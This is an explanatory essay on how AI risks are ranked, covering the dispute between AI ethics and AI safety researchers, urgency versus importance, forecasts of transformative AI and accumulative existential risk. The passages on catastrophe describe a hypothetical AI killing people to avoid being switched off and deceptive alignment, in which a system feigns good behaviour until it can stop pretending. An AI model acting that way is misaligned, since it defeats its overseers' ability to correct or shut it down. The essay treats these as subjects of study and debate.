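# Which AI risks are most urgent, and which policies would reduce several of them at once

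## What do people disagree about when they rank AI risks?

AI risks are the harms that building and using artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. They range from a company's software wrongly rejecting one job applicant to a sufficiently capable system causing human extinction, which some researchers think is possible. Governments, companies and universities cannot put equal effort into every risk, so they rank them, sometimes openly and often by default, through what they fund and test for. People who want AI governed have argued about that ranking for more than a decade.

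Present harms are damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black jobseeker over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its hiring software had filtered him out of more than 100 jobs. This could happen without anyone programming race or age into the software. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that it relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which count against some protected groups more than others. A federal judge let most of the case go forward in June 2026, but no court has yet found that the software discriminates. Workday says that employers keep full control of their hiring (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*, 2026). The evidence is firmer in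 medicine, where Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point to a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of institutions. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave the example of someone using AI to create a bioweapon deadlier than natural pandemics (quoted in Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*).

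Existential risk is narrower still, covering only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster from which people eventually recovered would not count. The usual example is loss of control, in which people deploy a system more intelligent than themselves with badly specified objectives and cannot reverse the decision. The system would not have to be conscious or malevolent. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the danger to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of giving objectives to such a system.

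### Two groups and how they fell out

Researchers who focus on present harms are usually called the "AI ethics" group, and those who focus on catastrophic and existential risk the "AI safety" group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sums up the difference by saying that the ethics group sees a problem of justice and the safety group a problem of control. It traces the ethics group to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Ethics researchers tend to explain failures by pointing to existing social inequalities, which AI systems absorb and spread. The safety group descends from philosophical writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its members tend to look for a badly specified objective within the system.

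The names "safety" and "ethics" both describe their groups poorly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people the police use it on. Concern for future generations is also an ethical position. Many people belong to neither group, or agree with parts of both.

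People disagree about whether attention should go to radically transformative future AI or to existing and near-term AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the first group "futurists" and the second "presentists". Both views have roots in the early history of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence, and other early researchers expected human-level AI soon. It did not arrive, and during the "AI winter" that followed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and grew wary of grand predictions, partly to protect its respectability.

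Two developments in the 2010s brought people worried about superintelligence into open conflict with people worried about present harms. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, began to work well enough for commercial products, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the futurist case in sober philosophical terms. Critics responded quickly. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the worry about superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination already under way. This was an early statement of what is now called the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

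Others tried to reconcile the two groups. Baum (2016) had already argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody need choose between the two sets of threats where one action would address both. His 2018 paper proposed dividing people instead by whether they pursue AI for its intellectual interest or for its effects on society, which puts presentists and futurists together in the second group. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake because policies and research habits that people settle on now could shape what happens much later, and because those who deal with today's problems could draw on the other group's skill at forecasting.

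One disagreement is over how much attention future risks should get relative to the harms AI already causes. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on existential risk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation. In support, the institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on that paper promptly objected. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed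 campaign citing their research* (2023).

Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the letter through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and concentrated power. That was an overstatement, since the signatories had asked for liability for AI-caused harm and for ways to mark synthetic media. In the same reply, Mitchell and her co-authors endorsed marking synthetic media and said developers should be responsible for their products' outputs. The two sides were much closer on what governments should require than their language suggested.

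Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which announced the sentence, also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the sentence doesn't mention them.

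In the research literature, the two fields mostly ignore each other and rarely clash. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields engaged with the other side. It classified 95.4% as having no real engagement and only 32 papers as outright confrontation. Researchers also mostly co-author within their own field. In 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

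The ranking also has consequences outside universities. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish frameworks that set out which dangers would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro, critics of the safety field, observe that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

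### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Much of the disagreement has been about "near-term" and "long-term" risks, terms that writers define inconsistently. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected the definitions in use and found that writers switched between standards, sometimes within a single text. For instance, a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on date and the second on technology, so an advanced system that arrived next year would fall under both.

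The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading about timing. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination by software will continue for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do serious damage within a decade. They also find the terms biased, since "near-term" suggests that people who focus on those risks are short-sighted, while "long-term" puts the other side in a better light.

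Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the pair with four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

- Capabilities: does the concern involve the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it involve immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

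"Near" and "long" might refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity have little to do with time and are closer to reasons for choosing one problem over another. These two reasons conflict, because anyone who looks for the largest possible harms will usually have to accept more speculation. Three cases show how much risks can differ on the four scales.

| | Biased hiring software | AI-aided cyberattack | Loss of control |
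|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Today's systems, and more so their successors | Systems that outmatch the people directing them |
| Impacts | Immediate, and possibly lasting | Mostly immediate | Permanent, in the worst case |
| Certainty | Mechanism well understood, extent in a given product often disputed | Methods familiar, worst case uncertain | Heavily disputed |
| Extremity | One lost job at a time, across very many applicants | From one firm's losses to many deaths | Up to extinction |

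Cyberattacks are hard to classify as either "near-term" or "long-term" risks. They don't require superintelligence, which suggests they are near-term, yet safety researchers count them among their central concerns because of how large they could become. The harm depends largely on what the attacker can reach. According to the Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, building AI into critical infrastructure may create vulnerabilities where an accident could kill a great many people. An attacker could presumably exploit the same weaknesses on purpose. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers were neglecting such middle cases because the debate had only two categories.

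Hiring software is hard to place on the impacts scale because its harm could compound, even though it looks like the clearest example of a present harm. Suppose a screening tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Each rejection then lengthens the gap and weakens the next application. If most employers used similar tools, a person could be shut out of work for years without any one employer having decided on it. More than 80% of US employers use some AI in recruitment, according to court filings cited by Black Enterprise. The Workday case may or may not help show whether such a spiral is happening, but the spiral would not require better AI than employers already have.

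Prunkl and Whittlestone raised the same possibility in general terms. They asked whether injustices that current systems perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how data-intensive applications might permanently change what people expect of privacy. They said most of their own research concerned the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists now or soon will. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore cannot dismiss today's systems without also arguing that their effects will fade or that something larger will outweigh them.

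### What Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about

Vague wording can also hide what an argument is about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to show that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity by asking researchers when they expected it to arrive. 67.5% answered that it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that Nick Bostrom's alarm had little expert support.

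Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's survey did not refute Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be close, and he thought the surveys he cited leaned too far towards early dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the most cited researchers in the field a similar question, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that a distant date is no reason to ignore a danger, since the same reasoning would have justified ignoring climate change.

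So the two men did not disagree much about dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that they differed over how important it was to work on the risk in 2016, and how tractable it was, meaning how much good such work could do so long before anyone had built the machine. A survey of arrival dates could not settle that disagreement, because it depends partly on whether the methods researchers develop early will still apply to the systems that eventually appear, and partly on how long a solution would take to find.

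Ng's remark about overcrowding on Mars is likewise a claim about what to do now. He meant that nobody can work productively on the problem before anyone has set foot on the planet, which leaves open how bad the outcome would be. Deciding which risk is worst is therefore different from deciding what to do first. A person can accept Bostrom's account of the danger in full and still agree with Ng that it is too early to work on it, or can think extinction very unlikely and still want a few people to start early because the work is slow.

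## What makes one AI risk more urgent than another?

A risk's importance is its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. Its urgency is how much people lose by acting on it later instead of now. A risk can be very important but hardly urgent if acting next year would work as well as acting today.

A risk's importance, meaning its expected harm, can differ from its urgency, meaning the harm that delay would add. In an invented example, a government has two policies to start but only one free team. The first policy deals with fraud and prevents 20 units of harm a year, so a year's delay adds 20 units of harm. The second deals with a catastrophe that would do 100,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of happening, so its importance is 1,000 units. Starting the second policy now would cut that chance to 0.9%, preventing 100 units of expected harm. Starting it next year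 would cut the chance only to 0.92%, preventing 80 units, so a year's delay again adds 20 units of expected harm.

The two policies are equally urgent because, whichever one the team starts with, delaying the other by a year prevents 20 fewer units. This holds even though the second policy prevents 100 units in all and the first would need five years to prevent as many.

The order depends on how much the catastrophe policy would still achieve if it started next year. If it would still cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.095 points, waiting would lose 5 units, and the team should begin with fraud. If it would cut the chance by only 0.05 points, waiting would lose 50 units, and the catastrophe policy should go first. The catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad in both cases, so proving that it is the worse risk doesn't show that the team should start there.

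Measuring different harms in the same unit requires a difficult judgement, such as how many defrauded pensioners count as much as one death. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about that.

### What the cost of delay depends on

A risk's urgency depends on how long the response takes to build as well as on when the harm is expected. Suppose forecasters expect one harm in 2032, and the response, perhaps a new inspectorate with trained staff, takes six years to build. Work has to begin in 2026. If they expect another harm at the start of 2028 but the response takes only six months, that work can wait until the middle of 2027. The first harm has the earlier deadline even though it is expected four years later. If the first harm came in 2030 instead, a response begun in 2026 would be ready two years too late.

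Six years is a reasonable figure. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

The deadline for acting on a risk may also fall well before the harm itself, so a government that planned around when the harm is expected could start too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI systems reach a given ability, the time until a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until people die.

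A risk is more urgent if its harm is permanent, because a late response cannot make up the loss. By contrast, a bank can refund a fraud victim and an employer can drop a biased hiring tool, though neither remedy repairs everything. Some present harms become harder to reverse as they go on. If a welfare office has dismissed its caseworkers and rebuilt its procedures around a faulty algorithm, removing the algorithm will become more expensive each year.

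Tractability, or how much a given amount of work would reduce a risk, can make the risk more or less urgent. If no available policy could lower the chance of a catastrophe, and no research could find one yet, a year's delay would do no harm, however terrible the catastrophe. That is close to Ng's view of superintelligence. Tractability also changes with time. Engineers who can examine an advanced system will know more than people now guessing at its design, which is a reason to wait, but by then companies may depend on the system too heavily to change it.

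Neglectedness is how little work other people are doing on a problem. The first few researchers usually find the easiest improvements, so one more person adds more to a group of five than to a group of five thousand. Ord expects work on AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which raises the value of doing it now. But neglect alone is a weak reason to prioritize a problem, since people may have ignored it because it is trivial or hopeless.

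### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before people can ignore it?

Much of the argument about existential risk is over whether to consider such a speculative danger at all. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings of existential risk as fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

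Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because sending one real patient home could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because it regards convicting the innocent as the worse error. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. He adds that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to do so with the certainty required.

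Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers estimated the risk at closer to 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggests the much stricter standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It is cruder than he admits, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Applying the limit to each new model would be very different from applying it to the whole future of the technology.

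The usual worry about this kind of reasoning is called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger threatens to cause enormous harm unless a passer-by hands over their wallet. However unlikely the passer-by thinks the threat is, the stranger can always name a harm so large that, even multiplied by its tiny probability, it outweighs the loss of the wallet. If that reasoning were sound, people would have to give in to any demand backed by a frightening enough threat.

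Price grants that this objection to acting on tiny probabilities is fair, and says that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher in a December 2024 survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%. These are guesses about something without precedent, and the survey's organisers caution against relying on them. Yet even if the median guess were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be 1 in 1,000, a risk nobody would accept on a flight.

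Price shows that the risk deserves attention, but his argument gives much less support to any particular policy, and the mugger objection can still apply there. In the invented example, an advocate who asserts that a policy would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points is claiming 20 units of benefit, as much as the fraud policy delivers in a year. Nobody can measure a change that small, or be sure that the policy wouldn't raise the chance by the same amount. The researchers' 10% is an estimate of the danger, so it doesn't help us judge how well a policy would work. An expensive policy needs a believable account of how it would prevent the harm, and preferably some evidence from a similar case.

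### When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

Forecasts matter here because many feared catastrophes depend on transformative AI, AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters have no agreed test for it, so they predict various proxies for it instead.

The research group AI Impacts ran the December 2024 survey, which drew on 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his latest estimate to a magazine in October (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The most alarming recent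 dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their views on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, from Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
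| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 50% chance by 2038 |
| Experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, from the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
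| Hassabis, from Tom's Guide | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance moved from 2042 to 2098. The survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large.

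But the last row and the experts' row describe similar milestones, so wording can't fully explain the difference between them. The experts gave only a 25% chance by 2039, and even that assumed the milestone would be reached this century. The two forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Its dates are therefore more useful for deciding whether governments should step in than for predicting when the milestone will be reached.

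New evidence also came out between the two forecasts. On 5 November the research group METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly can't check the conclusion. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single reason for their revision. Before the report, their most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November below 4%.

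Past forecasts give some reason to distrust the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts had mostly underestimated progress. The researchers in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score in September was 94%. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

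That last point fits Ramez Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely heavily on tests with clear right answers, while real work is messier. He compared the forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. METR's finding that the pace doubled also rests on well-specified tests. Todd and Naam could both be right if AI is improving faster than expected at problems that a computer can mark and more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job. Much then depends on whether a company must automate the rest of that job before its AI can speed up research dramatically.

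The forecasts have also moved in both directions. Among the forecasters followed in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for an AI researcher better than any human went from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Since one report can move a forecast by about three years, planning around a single year is unwise.

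### Quick work, slow work and an unknown date

Ord had reached that conclusion in March. He argued that people should hold "broad" timelines, spreading their probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AI soon, had a median of 2030 at the time for AI that matches top human experts, but he also saw about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own range was wider, with an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote.

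Officials could misuse such a wide range of dates in two ways. A minister might pick the most convenient date, since experts can't rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

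Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready, and should give that possibility somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations, training students and basic research. A book, for example, takes about five years from plan to influence. Ord saw a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, so a book has 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that slow is therefore the better choice if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one.

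A long wait for AI would also change which quick projects are worth doing. By 2035 the leading companies and governments could be different, and the public could be much angrier about lost jobs. Ord would therefore put less into plans that depend on the details of today's politics, and would avoid predictions that would discredit the people who made them if AI arrives late.

One commenter on the essay accepted its broad range of arrival dates for AI but still thought most people should concentrate on an early arrival. Plans for the next few years are easier to target because less will have changed, and work that helps with an early arrival prevents more harm because that case is more dangerous. The commenter also thought that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. If so, preparing for an early arrival sacrifices little.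 But the commenter offered this as an impression, and some of Ord's slow projects, such as training a generation of specialists, could not be rushed later if AI turned out to be further off.

The November forecasts strengthen the commenter's case for anyone who believes them. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and if that would make a new book on AI policy useless, the book's expected value falls to 35–65% of what it would otherwise be. To be the better choice, the book would have to be about one and a half to three times as valuable as a project that finishes in time. It would lose much less value on the Forecasting Research Institute's dates.

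Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under half. He rejects any plan that would not be ready by then, and any plan that would fail if the decisive events came later. Policies against present harms can pass both tests if they take effect quickly. The fraud policy in the invented example loses 20 units for every year of delay, whether transformative AI is two years away or fifty.

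## How do advocates argue for their own order of priorities?

### Present harms first

People who would start with present harms can usually identify the victims and explain how they were harmed. Policies to help those victims are also worth having on almost any forecast. According to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), more than a decade of evidence from banking, hiring and criminal justice shows that automated decisions give more power to whoever deploys the software, while the people subject to those decisions often don't know software is involved and can't challenge the result.

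Researchers can often measure such harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on a clue from the doctor's own diagnosis. A hospital that learns this can withdraw the tool or ask for a better one. Researchers can't inspect a superintelligent system this way because none has been built.

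Some critics also object to the political effects of talk of doom. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the *Nature* editorial that Huw Price attacked, argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and weakens demands for regulation. It also said such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, told KQED that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are two sides of the same coin.

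These critics did not change their minds as AI improved. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the rigorous methods already used in risk assessment. Engineers in other dangerous industries have to show how an accident could happen, so she can reasonably ask people who predict extinction to show how AI could cause it.

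The main weakness of this position is that the harms people can measure best may not be the largest. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) accused *Nature* of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, argued that critics who reject existential risk as too speculative often worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. It also argued that present harms were the less neglected problem. By its count, major AI conferences had at least ten papers on matters such as bias and fairness for every one on catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe by acting against what its developer or user intended.

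Research on hiring bias doesn't necessarily protect jobseekers, so the ten-to-one figure is little guide to how much remains to be done. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs AI Now, also answers the complaint about size. In *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, she argues that putting AI everywhere gives companies power to reshape society, which calls for "a different way of accounting for AI harms". If so, adding up individual wrongful rejections would miss most of the damage. But her argument loses some of the certainty that made present harms an attractive starting point, because a shift in power across a whole society is much harder to measure than the number of sepsis cases a program missed.

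### Catastrophe first

People who put catastrophe first worry that there would be no second chance. Engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, but they couldn't do that if the first serious AI failure killed everyone or left people unable to switch the system off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the extreme version of this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors were more cautious in *Science* in 2024, listing an "irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of advanced AI.

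*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two ideas behind most versions of the argument, both developed by Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have any final goal, so a very capable system could have a harmful or pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and then use everything they needed to live as raw material.

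A misaligned system might also behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, which researchers call deceptive alignment. If this happened, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that a system was safe, and developers could miss their chance to correct it.

Someone who counts only people alive today could still put extinction first. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion of them amounts to eight million expected deaths. That person would have to accept the probability and believe that some available policy would reduce it. Some philosophers also count future generations, which makes the loss far larger.

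*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the grounds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut their data centres and handed everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to executives who signed the statement and kept building AI, but as an argument about urgency it leaves out the time needed to prepare. The AI Futures Project gives antibiotic resistance as an example of a problem that would have been much easier to deal with decades ago.

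Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That number reflected incomplete measurements, and further observations settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war, by contrast, would mostly reflect events that nobody can know in advance. They also distrust any calculation that multiplies the harm of an AI catastrophe by its probability, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate that probability.

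The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war doesn't fit the distinction either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The project admits that AI is harder to predict than nuclear war, but says the difference is only one of degree. It also points to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. The project thinks they were wrong to respond to great uncertainty by acting as though things were certainly safe.

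This reply refutes the idea that policymakers can set a speculative risk aside. It is a weaker argument against learning more before acting, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research into AI risks. Astronomers had seven years to track YR4. Forecasters disagree most about whether AI researchers have anything like that long.

### Can present harms build up into a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is a mistake to treat present harms and existential risk as separate problems, as both sides have so far. She calls the usual account of existential risk "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a permanent decline. In her alternative, "accumulative" existential risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up similarly, through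 greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor.

Her main illustration is an imaginary world in 2040, in which the catastrophe develops as follows:

1. Several harms grow separately. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals break into household devices that are connected to the internet.
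2. The harms start to reinforce one another. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments increase it, which weakens democratic institutions further. Errors made by one AI system spread to other systems that use its output.
3. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once.
4. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot.
5. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well.
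6. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The cyberattack in the third step would do much less damage to a healthier society. Kasirzadeh argues that nobody would have called any one of the earlier harms existential on its own.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. The scenario is a better argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version.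 Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think such gradual risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also note that her account depends heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about what companies will do with AI in the ordinary pursuit of profit.

The chain is also too complicated to predict, as Kasirzadeh recognises. She gives no probability for it, and figures in her scenario, such as the 40% figure for lost jobs, are illustrations, not forecasts. She proposes computer simulations and a network of monitoring bodies, similar to the regulators who monitor risks to the whole financial system. Without that work, it is hard to say whether the accumulative route is more likely than the decisive one. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible, and wants safety researchers to give the two equal attention.

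Her argument can still help rank present harms against one another. On her account, attacks on power grids and the loss of a shared source of reliable news deserve extra attention because they would make every later crisis harder to survive. She doesn't think every social harm has existential implications. An unfair rejection by hiring software matters mainly because of its effect on the applicant, unless such rejections become common enough to destabilise the economy.

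### AI as normal technology

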